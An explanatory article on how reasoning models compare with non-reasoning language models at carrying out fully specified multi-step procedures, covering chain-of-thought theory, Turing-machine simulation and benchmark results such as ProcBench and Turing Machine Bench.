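# How reasoning models follow multi-step procedures, compared with non-reasoning models

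## What counts as following a procedure, and what is a reasoning model?

A procedure is a list of steps, given in advance, that leads to a result without any search for a method. Examples include long division and splitting a text into chunks, processing each chunk in turn and combining the results. People now give such instructions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2024, a growing share of these models write out long working before they answer, and these are usually called reasoning models or thinking models. Whether the extra working makes them better at following a procedure than other language models depends heavily on which two things a study compares.

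### Tokens, written steps and reasoning training

A language model reads and writes tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. To produce each token, the model runs the text so far through its layers once, which is called a forward pass. It then adds the new token to the text and begins the next forward pass. The context window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that a model can use at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* model page lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens for the company's most capable system, with output limited to 128,000 tokens.

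A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. A non-reasoning model will often produce one if the prompt asks it to work step by step. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model as one with this behaviour built in, mostly by reinforcement learning. During training, the model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and each update makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. The chain of thought that the finished model writes is called its reasoning trace.

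OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent reasoning model, but OpenAI released neither its reasoning chains nor its training recipe. Much of what is publicly known about these models comes instead from DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model whose weights anyone can download. Marjanović and colleagues describe how DeepSeek made it. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-base, a model with 671 billion parameters, and applied reinforcement learning directly, rewarding correct answers and correct formatting. The resulting model, R1-Zero, wrote longer responses as training went on and began to reconsider earlier steps, often with a "wait" or an "alternatively". Its responses also mixed languages and were hard to read. DeepSeek therefore fine-tuned the base model on cleaned-up worked solutions, some of them from R1-Zero, and ran reinforcement learning again. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning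 examples and added 200,000 examples of other kinds. It then trained the original base model on the whole set and ran a last round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into smaller models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters by training them to imitate R1's output. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) uses two of these distilled models, which are common in laboratory work because they take little compute to run and researchers can inspect their internals.

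The accuracy reward in this recipe depends on the answer, so a model that reached the right answer by another route would earn the same accuracy reward as one that followed the procedure in the prompt.

### A worked example

One example of a multi-step procedure is to split the string "abcdefghijkl" into chunks of four letters, reverse each chunk, and join the chunks in their original order.

| Step | Operation | Result |
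| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | abcdefghijkl |
| 1 | Split into chunks of four | abcd, efgh, ijkl |
| 2 | Reverse the first chunk | dcba, efgh, ijkl |
| 3 | Reverse the second chunk | dcba, hgfe, ijkl |
| 4 | Reverse the third chunk | dcba, hgfe, lkji |
| 5 | Join | dcbahgfelkji |

The information that has to pass from one step to the next is the state. After step 3 the state consists of the three strings and also of the fact that the third chunk is next. (Alphabetical order happens to give this away here. With a random string, nothing in the letters would show which chunks are already reversed.)

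The task is small, but it requires a model to do six things. The model has to find the chunk boundaries, after "d" and after "h", which may fall inside tokens. It has to keep track of which chunk it is on, apply the same operation to the third chunk as to the first, and store "dcba" while it works on "efgh". It then has to join the reversed chunks in their original order, because joining them back to front gives "lkjihgfedcba", the result of reversing the whole string, which is a different task. Finally, it has to stop after the third chunk.

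Now suppose a model writes "hgef" for the second chunk and does everything else properly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines step accuracy so that each update is judged on its own, whether or not the state before it was right. Four of the five steps are correct by that measure, so the run scores 80%. Its task accuracy is zero, because task accuracy is the share of whole procedures completed without a mistake. *ProcBench* (Fujisawa, Nobe and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of step-by-step tasks on strings, lists and numbers, uses prefix accuracy, which is the number of correct states before the first mismatch, divided by the length of the longer of the two sequences, the model's and the correct one. Only the states after steps 1 and 2 match here, so the run scores 2/5, or 40%. A percentage for "procedure following" therefore means little unless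 the reader knows which measure produced it. Horizon length is the number of steps at which task accuracy falls below a chosen threshold, usually 50%.

### Execution, planning and constraints on the output

Sinha and colleagues distinguish planning (deciding which steps to take and in what order) from execution (carrying out those steps). The table above is a plan, and a model that works down it is only executing. The model would have to plan if the prompt instead gave the first and last strings and asked for the shortest series of swaps between neighbouring letters that turns the first into the last.

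The distinction matters because a wrong answer looks the same in both cases. To isolate execution, Sinha and colleagues put a dictionary in the prompt that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn they supply one or more words, and the model has to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. The dictionary supplies all the knowledge and the list of words supplies the plan, so the model only has to carry it out. They chose short words and two-digit numbers to limit errors caused by tokenization. In the tasks used by Fujisawa and colleagues, the prompt similarly spells out the whole procedure, the model needs almost no knowledge beyond basic English, and each step is easy for a person.

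The line between planning and following a procedure is less sharp in practice than in the definitions. "Reverse each chunk" doesn't specify how to reverse one, so the model still has to do a little planning within the step. Realistic tasks also often have several correct plans, so a model can depart from the one it was given and still be right. Sinha and colleagues list this as a limitation of their design, in which using the wrong words would almost always give the wrong total.

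Following a procedure also differs from obeying a constraint on the output. "Answer in fewer than fifty words" constrains only the finished text, so the model can produce it in any way, and a program can check compliance by counting words. A procedure specifies the steps, and the finished text may not show whether the model followed them. For example, a model could produce "dcbahgfelkji" by copying letters 4, 3, 2, 1, 8, 7 and so on, without ever splitting the string. Fujisawa and colleagues observe that researchers studying instruction following have mostly looked at the final output, so they ask models to report every intermediate state. High scores for respecting word limits or formats are therefore weak evidence that a model can follow long procedures.

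### Four comparisons

Studies compare a reasoning model with one of four baselines: a non-reasoning model that answers directly, a non-reasoning model told to write out its steps, the same model with its thinking switched off, or a non-reasoning model that the same developer trained separately.

A direct answer tests how much of a procedure a model can carry out without writing out its steps. This restricts the model more on some tasks than on others. In the chunk example, the answer itself records some progress, because the model has already written "dcba" when it starts on "hgfe". In the running-total task with several words per turn, the answer is one number and no partial sum is ever visible. On that task, Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 failed within a handful of steps when it answered directly, while R1, which wrote out its steps, managed more than a hundred. Written steps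 extend what any model of this type can do, with or without special training, so a gap between a reasoning model and one that answers directly may be due entirely to the written steps.

Telling the non-reasoning model to write its steps removes most of that confound and gives a more informative baseline for measuring the effect of training. The two conditions still differ, however. The prompted model usually writes less, and Marjanović and colleagues note that it tends to pursue a single approach without checking the result, whereas a reasoning model verifies and backtracks. Any remaining gap could come from better steps, from checking, or from more tokens. The comparison is also harder to run over many turns of conversation. Thinking models normally run with the traces of earlier turns deleted, but when Sinha and colleagues deleted a prompted model's written steps in the same way, it stopped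 writing them.

Comparing one model with thinking switched on and off keeps the size, training data and weights the same, but it also leaves the reasoning training in place. Often the switch is only a few tokens. In *What Is Reasoning*, the software developer Ronacher (2026) explains that some systems turn thinking off by starting the model's reply with the marker that closes the thinking section, so the model continues as if its thinking were over. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a second model judge the answers that three sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight family from Alibaba, gave with thinking off. The judge found reasoning in the visible text of 92 to 100% of them.

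Wang and colleagues also measured how much this can distort a comparison. They fine-tuned one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, in three ways, each time on 80,000 examples: long reasoning traces only, short solutions only, or a mixture of the two with a switch for thinking. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the switchable model scored 86% with thinking on and 77% with it off. The model trained only on long traces scored 87%, and the one trained only on short solutions scored 53%. The measured benefit of thinking was therefore 9 points within the switchable model and 34 points between the two specialised models. With thinking off, the switchable model also wrote about seven times as much as the model trained on short solutions. The experiment tested problem solving rather than the execution of a given procedure, and the training used imitation without reinforcement learning, so the size of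 the distortion may not carry over. Its direction probably does, because any reasoning left in the "off" condition shrinks the measured gap.

Further training can blur the two modes more. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-8B with its thinking off. Accuracy on 90 competition problems rose from 17% to 43%, and reflection words such as "wait" rose from 1.3 to 13 per response. The researchers then found a small part of the model's internal activity that separates the two modes and reset it to the original model's values during generation. This removed three quarters of the gain, which means that much of the improvement in the non-thinking mode came from the return of thinking-mode behavior.

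Researchers cannot compare some of the strongest commercial models with reasoning on and off, because their reasoning cannot be turned off. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no setting without reasoning, although GPT-6.1 Terra and two other models do. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* lists Claude Opus 5.5 and the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models among those that reject a request to disable thinking, and Google Cloud says the same of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Turning reasoning on does not guarantee a reasoning trace either, because in Anthropic's adaptive mode a model may skip thinking on a simple request, and a short procedure could well count as one.

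The remaining option is to compare separately trained models, which shows what a user gains by choosing one over the other but seldom shows why. Fujisawa and colleagues tested o1-preview and o1-mini alongside GPT-4o and models from other companies. OpenAI has not published how it trained o1, so nobody outside the company can say how much of a difference comes from reasoning training and how much from other changes in data or method. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 make a better pair because they were trained from the same base model, though they still differ in everything DeepSeek did to that base afterwards.

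### Hidden and summarised traces

A reasoning trace is ordinary text, and anyone can read it in full with open-weight models such as R1, but commercial developers mostly withhold it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that reasoning tokens use context-window space and are billed, but that users see only the number of tokens and, on request, a summary. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason. Anthropic does not return the raw chain of thought either. It offers a summary written by a different model, which newer Claude models omit by default, and several of these models may refuse prompts that try to elicit their reasoning in the answer. Google also offers summaries of Gemini's thoughts. Access has narrowed over time. AWS's *Extended thinking* records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking output, while customers who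 wanted the same from Claude 4 models had to ask their account team.

This is a serious loss for studying procedures, because a summary drops the details that show how the model carried out each step. In the chunk example, "Reversed each chunk and joined them" could describe a flawless run, a run in which the model wrote "hgef" and then noticed and corrected it, or a run in which it lost its place and started again. A token count shows that something took long, but not what. Researchers can ask for the intermediate states as part of the answer, as Fujisawa and colleagues do, but a reasoning model writes that answer after its hidden reasoning ends, so it may be reconstructing the states it lists. Claims about what happens at each step therefore rest mainly on open-weight models, and for the strongest commercial systems the evidence is mostly whether the final output was right.

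## Why does writing out the steps let a model carry out longer procedures?

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network with a fixed number of layers. A model with 60 layers does 60 rounds of computation for each token it produces, however many steps the prompt describes. A longer prompt adds material to process in parallel within each round, but it doesn't add rounds. To do more rounds in sequence, the model has to write a token and read it back in another pass through the layers. If it writes a hundred tokens, it runs a hundred passes, and each one can build on the tokens already written.

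### The parity of a bit string

The parity of a string of 0s and 1s is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. One procedure for finding it is to start at 0, read the bits from left to right, and flip the result at every 1. For the string 1011001 this gives:

| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running result | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

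A model that writes down the running result needs only the previous result and the next bit to produce each new token. The seven-thousandth step is therefore no harder than the seventh, provided that the model can still find the right bit.

In a single pass, the model can't spend one round on each bit of a long string, so it needs a method that handles many bits at once. It could combine neighbouring bits in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. That takes three rounds for seven bits and ten for a thousand, and a long enough string will need more rounds than the model has layers. The model could instead count the 1s. Attention, the part of each layer that gathers information from earlier tokens, can average all the bits in one round. Here the average is 4/7, and later computation can convert that to a count of four, which is even. This only works if the model's internal numbers are precise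 enough to distinguish 4/7 from 5/7, and longer strings need more precision.

Whether parity needs written steps depends on numerical precision. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per internal number can't compute the parity of arbitrarily long strings in one pass. It can if the number of bits is allowed to grow with the logarithm of the input length. In practice, a single layer was enough when the researchers trained a separate model for each string length.

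A better example of a task that needs the steps is tracking five objects through a list of rearrangements to find where each one ends up. The order of the rearrangements matters, so a simple count can't give the answer. When Li and colleagues trained small transformers to answer directly, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five objects. Models that wrote the arrangement after each step learned the task. A third set of models was trained to predict the intermediate arrangements but never got them back as input. These models received the same extra information during training and still did much worse, so the benefit came from getting the steps back as input.

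### Which problems become solvable

The theory treats a forward pass as a circuit, a network of logic gates. The circuit's depth, which is the longest path from an input to the output, stays the same however long the input is. Most theorems assume log precision, meaning that the number of bits in each internal number is proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Under that assumption, a transformer can solve in one pass only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, which makes counting easy. Li and colleagues prove that constant precision limits a forward pass to AC⁰, the smaller class without majority gates.

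In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much the written steps add to what a transformer can compute under log precision. The table compares their results with those for constant precision, for an input of n tokens.

| Written steps | Log precision | Constant precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | At most TC⁰ | At most AC⁰, which excludes parity |
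| About log n | At most L, the problems solvable with logarithmic memory | Still at most AC⁰ |
| About n | All regular languages | All regular languages |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time | Exactly the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve |

The third row matters most for procedures. A regular language can be recognized by a finite automaton, which reads its input once and has a fixed number of possible states, updating its current state after each symbol. Computing the running parity takes two states, and tracking the five objects takes 120. Procedures that make one pass through a list while keeping a small amount of state work the same way and need roughly one written step per item. A much shorter chain does little, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a concrete problem on which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

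In Li and colleagues' proof, a model simulates any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens, each the output of one gate. To produce the next token, attention retrieves the values of that gate's two inputs from the text, and the rest of the layer combines them. Each written token becomes part of the input, so the computation for the next gate starts again from the bottom layer with the model's full depth available.

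*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves something similar for two tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, with all numbers taken modulo a prime. To answer directly, a transformer of fixed depth would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. If it writes out its working in ordinary mathematical notation, five layers are enough for arithmetic of any length and four for the equations. The total amount of calculation is modest, but too much of it has to happen in sequence for the model to answer directly. The paper's experiments are consistent with these proofs. Across four tasks, accuracy without steps was mostly below 60%, while models trained on worked solutions learned the tasks and could also handle longer inputs than they had seen in training.

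The impossibility results concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't give the length at which a particular 60-layer model will fail. The results for rearrangements and arithmetic also depend on TC⁰ being smaller than a class called NC¹, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results rely on constructions that use an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered normalisation step.

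In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) ask what an already trained model can still do if its chain of thought disappears before it answers. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit can reach on it. Replacing the chain with anything that doesn't depend on its content keeps accuracy at or below this ceiling, however the model was trained. A row of dots, for example, gives the model more forward passes, but the dots are the same whatever the earlier passes computed, so they carry no state forward.

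Their main test was again a list of rearrangements of five objects, drawn from a set of 60, so guessing succeeds one time in 60. Four-layer transformers that wrote out the running result solved lists of 8 to 128 items, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain. Models that wrote fewer steps than the list had items did not solve the task. Open-weight reasoning models, given the problem in words, also fell to chance without their chains. On the mathematics problems in MATH-500 and AIME, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by 52 to 82 percentage points. This result is harder to interpret, because nobody knows the ceiling for these problems and reasoning models have had little training in answering without a chain. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain did not lower accuracy, presumably because one of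 them already stated the answer.

### Simulating a Turing machine

A Turing machine is a minimal mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol, a head positioned over one cell, and a finite set of states. For each combination of state and symbol under the head, a table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move, and the next state. The machine keeps applying these rules until it reaches a halting condition. To compute the parity of a string, it needs a state for "even" and a state for "odd", and it moves right through the string, switching state at every 1. According to the Church–Turing thesis, for every algorithm there is a Turing machine that can carry it out. A universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine from a description on its tape.

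A transformer can't overwrite its text the way a Turing machine overwrites its tape. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each token the model writes instead records one step of the machine. To take the next step, the model works out the head's position from all the moves so far and looks up the last symbol written there. A run of t machine steps therefore takes only t tokens, but the context has to hold the whole history, and the model's internal numbers need more bits as the run gets longer.

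In *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, Li and Wang (2025) simulate a Turing machine using a fixed number of parameters, fixed precision, and a context window only about as long as the tape. An earlier construction of theirs met the same conditions but wrote about s tokens per machine step, where s is the number of tape cells in use. The context worked like a queue, with the model reading at the front and writing at the back, so it had to copy out the entire tape to get back to a given cell. The new construction divides the tape among several queues of increasing size. Cells near the head sit in the small queues, and transfers from the large queues, which take many tokens, are rare. This reduces the number of tokens written per machine step to the order of s^(6k/K), where k is the number of tapes and K is the number of attention heads per layer multiplied by the number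 of layers.

Li and Wang put K between 1,000 and 10,000 for modern language models. If K is 6,000 and there are two tapes, the exponent is 0.002. For a million cells, the factor that depends on tape length drops from a million to less than 2, though the notation leaves out constant factors.

### From "can simulate" to "does simulate"

These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, with researchers choosing the weights by hand so that every step comes out right. Training chooses weights that reduce error on the training data, and it is not guaranteed to find the same weights or any that are equally exact. Researchers therefore have to measure how many steps a trained model completes before its first mistake.

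Written steps can help much less in practice than in theory, as letter counting shows. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (Zhang, Cao and You, 2024) tested whether GPT-4o-mini, a small non-reasoning model that is now well out of date, could count the a's in random strings of a's and b's. In theory, a running count in the text is all the model needs, but on strings of 30 to 40 letters it was right 2% of the time with written steps and 6% without. The letters ran together, so each token contained several of them, and a miscount inside one token carried through to the end. When Zhang and colleagues kept the model and procedure the same but added punctuation that gave every letter its own token, accuracy with written steps rose to 56%, against 8% without.

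Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, tried to close the gap for one existing model, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001. They translated a universal Turing machine with 15 states and 2 tape symbols into a Lag system, a model of computation that works on a string of symbols. At each step, a Lag system looks up the first two symbols in a table of rules, adds one or two symbols to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. The translation produced 2,027 rules over 262 symbols, and the researchers put all the rules in the system prompt. For each step, the model received this prompt and the next two symbols, and its reply was added to the end of the string. The researchers set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seeds so that the same input would always produce the same reply. They tested every rule and, after some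 experimentation with the wording, found one prompt with which the model applied all 2,027 correctly.

This is close to a proof by exhaustion. The model's input at each step is only the rules and two symbols, so those 2,027 cases cover every step of every program. The result is much stronger than a hand-built construction because it uses the released model's weights. But the design also removes most of what makes a long procedure hard. Each step is a table lookup, and the sliding window contains exactly the two symbols needed, so the model never has to keep its place in a growing text or recall a result from a thousand steps earlier. The simulation is also extremely slow: for a string of 100 symbols, moving the simulated head one cell left takes 200 model calls, and moving it one cell right can take about a million.

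Schuurmans and colleagues note that expressivity theorems do not address whether a model could learn the required weights from data. That objection does not apply to their own result, but the result covers only one carefully chosen prompt and an unusual way of running the model. It does not show how well the same model would follow a page of ordinary instructions within a single response. Turing Machine Bench, a later benchmark, tests models on this general kind of step-by-step execution.

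### How writing steps became a habit

The practice is older than most of this theory. Merrill and Sabharwal credit Nye and colleagues (2021) with the scratchpad, a space where a model writes intermediate results before it answers. Chain-of-thought prompts with worked examples followed in 2022, and researchers then found that "let's think step by step" could be enough without any examples.

Jojic, Wang and Jojic (2023), in *GPT is becoming a Turing machine*, used prompts to make models from the now-dated GPT-3 family execute algorithms step by step. One prompt traced bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are out of order, on the list 2, 3, 1, 5. It spelled out every comparison, the reason for each swap and the complete state afterwards, using the same wording each time. Given a new list, GPT-3 continued in the same format until the list was in order and reported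 the correct number of swaps. A similar prompt raised accuracy on a set of logic puzzles from 32% to 76%, even though its algorithm contained a bug. After writing the line that marked the end of execution, the versions of GPT tuned for code tended to make up a new problem and start solving it instead of stopping. Jojic and colleagues also had to write the format by hand for each algorithm.

Training can teach a model to use such a format. In *The Imitation Game*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 18 tasks, wrote Python programs that printed a trace as they carried out each task, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on the traces. Their method, TAIL, writes out every loop as a plain sequence of steps, makes each step a single elementary operation, and has the model copy out the values it needs before it operates on them. Copying matters because a value may be thousands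 of tokens back, and it is harder to retrieve the value and compute with it in the same token than to do one after the other.

On the addition of large numbers, the TAIL model scored 97% at the lengths it had trained on and 86.5% in the longest range, where the better of two earlier trace formats scored 35%. Removing any of the three features usually lowered accuracy. In a task based on a greedy algorithm, accuracy on the longest inputs fell from 62% to 31% without the copying and to 11% without the unrolled loops. On a dynamic-programming task, however, accuracy on the longest inputs was two or three points higher without either feature. Hua and colleagues also report better results than DeepSeek-R1 on these tasks. But their model was trained on 100,000 examples of each task and R1 had no such training, so the comparison shows that a small model can learn a machine-like format but is little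 evidence of which model reasons better in general. Traces without any human-sounding reasoning worked as well as traces with it.

Reinforcement learning removed the need to write the traces in advance. The serial-computation argument may partly explain why R1-Zero's responses grew longer during this training. If a problem is beyond what a single pass can compute, attempts that include useful intermediate results succeed more often, and training reinforces them. Reinforcement learning did not raise the limit on a single pass in experiments by He and colleagues, who used three common algorithms to train small transformers on lists of 32 rearrangements. Without the chain of thought, accuracy fell to the level of guessing in every case.

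## How do the two kinds of model compare on short, fully specified procedures?

The argument about serial computation implies that if reasoning models gain mainly from writing down the state, then on short procedures a non-reasoning model that also writes the state after every step should perform almost as well. A non-reasoning model that has to answer immediately should do much worse. Published comparisons only partly fit this prediction. None of them includes the strongest models of autumn 2026, so the gaps between the two kinds of model are more informative than the scores.

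### ProcBench: every model lists its states

Fujisawa and colleagues released ProcBench in October 2024. It has 5,520 questions, 240 for each of 23 tasks. Each task has a fixed set of instructions, and its questions take between 2 and 25 steps. In Split1 the model cuts a string at given positions, and in Split2 it splits substrings according to pairs of indices. Other tasks include rotating part of a string, counting letters and sorting a string by swaps.

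In the task DeleteChar, the model removes letters from a string one at a time, in the order given, and reports the string after each removal. One question gives the string "hchouumkd" and eight letters to remove:

| Step | Letter to remove | Correct state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | c | hhouumkd |
| 2 | u | hhoumkd |
| 3 | h | houmkd |
| 4 | k | houmd |
| 5 | d | houm |
| 6 | o | hum |
| 7 | h | um |
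| 8 | m | u |

A model that gets the first three states right and then removes the wrong letter has a prefix accuracy of 3/8. Its sequential match is 0, because sequential match is 1 only if the whole list is correct and 0 otherwise. The average sequential match is therefore the fraction of questions on which the model gets every state right, including the intermediate ones.

Fujisawa and colleagues tested two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, and five non-reasoning models. The table gives the sequential match for both reasoning models and for the two non-reasoning models with the highest overall scores.

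| Model | 2–6 steps | 7–16 steps | 17–25 steps | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 65.6% | 56.3% | 33.3% | 49.6% |
| o1-mini | 72.2% | 48.4% | 21.4% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4o | 39.6% | 28.5% | 20.4% | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.5% | 22.1% | 11.5% | 23.0% |

GPT-4o also had to write out every state, so it can't have done worse simply because it left steps unwritten. But the o1 models could work through the procedure in a hidden trace and check it before writing the list, whereas GPT-4o had to get each state right as it wrote it.

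On the longest questions, o1-mini completed 21% of the lists and GPT-4o completed 20%. But o1-mini usually got further before its first mistake, with a prefix accuracy of 51% against GPT-4o's 34%. Most non-reasoning models became much less reliable after about five correct steps, while the two o1 models declined more gradually.

Even o1-preview got a third of the lists wrong on the shortest questions, which is odd because each step is trivial for a person. Length can't be the main cause. Fujisawa and colleagues found that o1-preview got the first step wrong about as often on short questions as on long ones, which suggests that some failures came from misreading the instructions. Scoring may have caused others, because GPT-4o converted all seven models' answers into a standard format before a program graded them, and any conversion error counted against the model being tested. A model could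 also score zero on prefix accuracy by listing the starting string as its first state, which the instructions forbid. This was probably uncommon, because it would leave the final state correct, yet the share of correct final states was almost the same as the share of perfect lists.

Difficulty also varied between tasks. Some models stayed accurate at every length on FindCyclic, which involves moving a number of places around a circle of letters, but many struggled with sorting and with filling words into a sentence. The overall figures pool all 23 tasks, so they don't show how well any model does on a single task, such as splitting a string. The scores describe models from 2024, now two years old, but they still show that a reasoning model can have a large lead when every model writes its states.

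### Turing Machine Bench: a queue of symbols

Wu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models*, found that reasoning models had a much less consistent lead on a task that also requires models to write out states. Their benchmark, Turing Machine Bench, uses tag systems, which are close relatives of the Lag system that Schuurmans and colleagues ran on Gemini. A tag system has a queue of symbols, a rule for each symbol, and a fixed number m. At each step, the model reads the first symbol in the queue, appends the symbols its rule specifies, and deletes the first m symbols. The system halts when the queue has fewer than m symbols. When m is at least 2, tag systems can carry out any computation a Turing machine can.

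In one example, m is 2 and the rules are A → EDABC, B → D, C → EEEDD, D → BC and E → D.

| Step | First symbol | Append | Delete | Queue afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | | | B A E E C |
| 1 | B | D | B A | E E C D |
| 2 | E | D | E E | C D D |
| 3 | C | E E E D D | C D | D E E E D D |
| 4 | D | B C | D E | E E D D B C |

This system halts after 18 steps, when only a D is left. Schuurmans and colleagues gave Gemini the next two symbols at every step, but here the model has to keep track of the whole queue in its own text, and some queues grow long.

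Wu and colleagues generated 100 systems with five symbols each and ran them for up to 30 steps. The prompt included the rules and a worked example. Models had to write out the queue after every step and could not write code. The table compares the pass rate, which is the share of runs without a mistake, with the average share of correct queues across the steps. It covers two Qwen models, versions of them distilled from R1, and DeepSeek's pair of models.

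| Non-reasoning model | Correct queues | Pass rate | Reasoning model | Correct queues | Pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10% | 0% | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 30% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18% | 7% | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 34% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87% | 82% | DeepSeek-R1 | 72% | 45% |

The distilled models got more queues right than their non-reasoning counterparts, though few runs of either kind were perfect. Among DeepSeek's models, the non-reasoning kind did better, by a margin too large to be chance. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini passed 11% and 7%, against 26% for the non-reasoning GPT-4.1. But a reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the best score, 94%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on passed 69%.

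V3's success on Turing Machine Bench fits the serial-computation argument well. The required format makes V3 write out the state, and it then outperforms R1 by a wide margin. V3 failed early on the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, where it answered directly.

R1's poor result is harder to explain. The default output limit was 16,384 tokens. If it applied to R1, the trace and the answer would have shared it, so some runs may have been cut off. That can't explain all the failures, because 55% of runs failed and at most about 28% can have ended without any correct state, given that R1 got 72% of the queues right on average. R1 also has to repeat in its answer the states it worked out in the trace, and it can make mistakes at either step. Wu and colleagues observe that more tokens did not always bring better results, and that some very long outputs were just repetition.

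They also report a strong correlation (0.88) between the pass rate and the average score on three hard tests of mathematics and science. They calculated it from 12 models, which did not include DeepSeek-V3, o1-mini or o3-mini. o3-mini averaged 88% on those tests but passed only 7% of the tag systems, so a model can evidently be good at solving problems and still be poor at carrying out a given procedure. Including o3-mini would have weakened the correlation.

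A procedure can get harder without getting longer. Wu and colleagues tested this by varying m. With a larger m, the model must count off more symbols at every step, and one miscount makes the rest of the run wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance was stable for m from 2 to 9, declined from 10 onwards, and was close to zero above 15. When they kept m at 2 and let ten of Gemini's runs continue past step 30, the first mistake came anywhere between step 16 and step 683, but these runs are evidence about much longer procedures.

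Reasoning models also make errors on simple steps in other benchmarks. *L0-Reasoning Bench* (2025) describes L0-Bench, which requires models to write the execution trace of a simple program. Of the 20 models tested, even the latest reasoning models made errors. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models of very different sizes, most of them reasoning models, and found that they averaged 63% accuracy on arithmetic procedures of only five steps.

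### Chains of equal variables: yes or no

The gap becomes very large when the non-reasoning model has to answer with only a yes or a no. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of equalities between pairs of variables, then asked whether two particular variables are equal. For example, a1 = a2 and a2 = a3 together imply that a1 = a3. One reliable method is to write down every variable listed as equal to the first, then every variable listed as equal to those, and continue until the second variable appears or no variables remain to add. The standard prompt explains the rules of equality but leaves the model to find the chain, so the task involves some search and is less fully specified than ProcBench.

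With 144 variables, DeepSeek-V3.2's error rate peaked above 90% with thinking off and at about 1% with thinking on. GPT-5-mini also peaked at about 1%, and a May 2025 version of R1 at 3.4%. Gemini 3 Flash, which Zheng and colleagues class as a non-reasoning model, peaked at about 22%, so error rates varied widely among the non-reasoning models.

The two kinds of model also fail on different lists, which says something about how they arrive at their answers. Zheng and colleagues made each list by including every possible pair of the n variables with probability p. This is a standard random graph, in which the variables are points, the statements are links, and two variables are equal if a path connects them. As p rises, the graph changes abruptly at two thresholds:

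| | p = 1/n | p = ln n/(n − 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value for 144 variables | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| Expected number of statements | about 72 | about 358 |
| State of the graph | Small groups begin to merge into one large group | The last isolated variables join the large group |
| Shortest chain between two equal variables | Often long | Usually about three links |

R1 made most of its errors nearer the first threshold, where the chains are longest, while DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking off made most of its errors near the second threshold, where almost all the variables are equal.

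R1 made errors most often on the longest chains, as one would expect from a model that works link by link, because each extra link is another step that can go wrong. The amount of text can't explain this pattern, because R1 did better on the list at the second threshold, which is about five times as long. R1's chance of error at each link also doesn't seem to be fixed. Its error rate rose from 0.04% for chains of three links to 0.78% for chains of seven, while a fixed chance would have raised it to only about 0.09%. Longer chains probably also take more searching, since the model has to rule out more dead ends and keep track of more variables.

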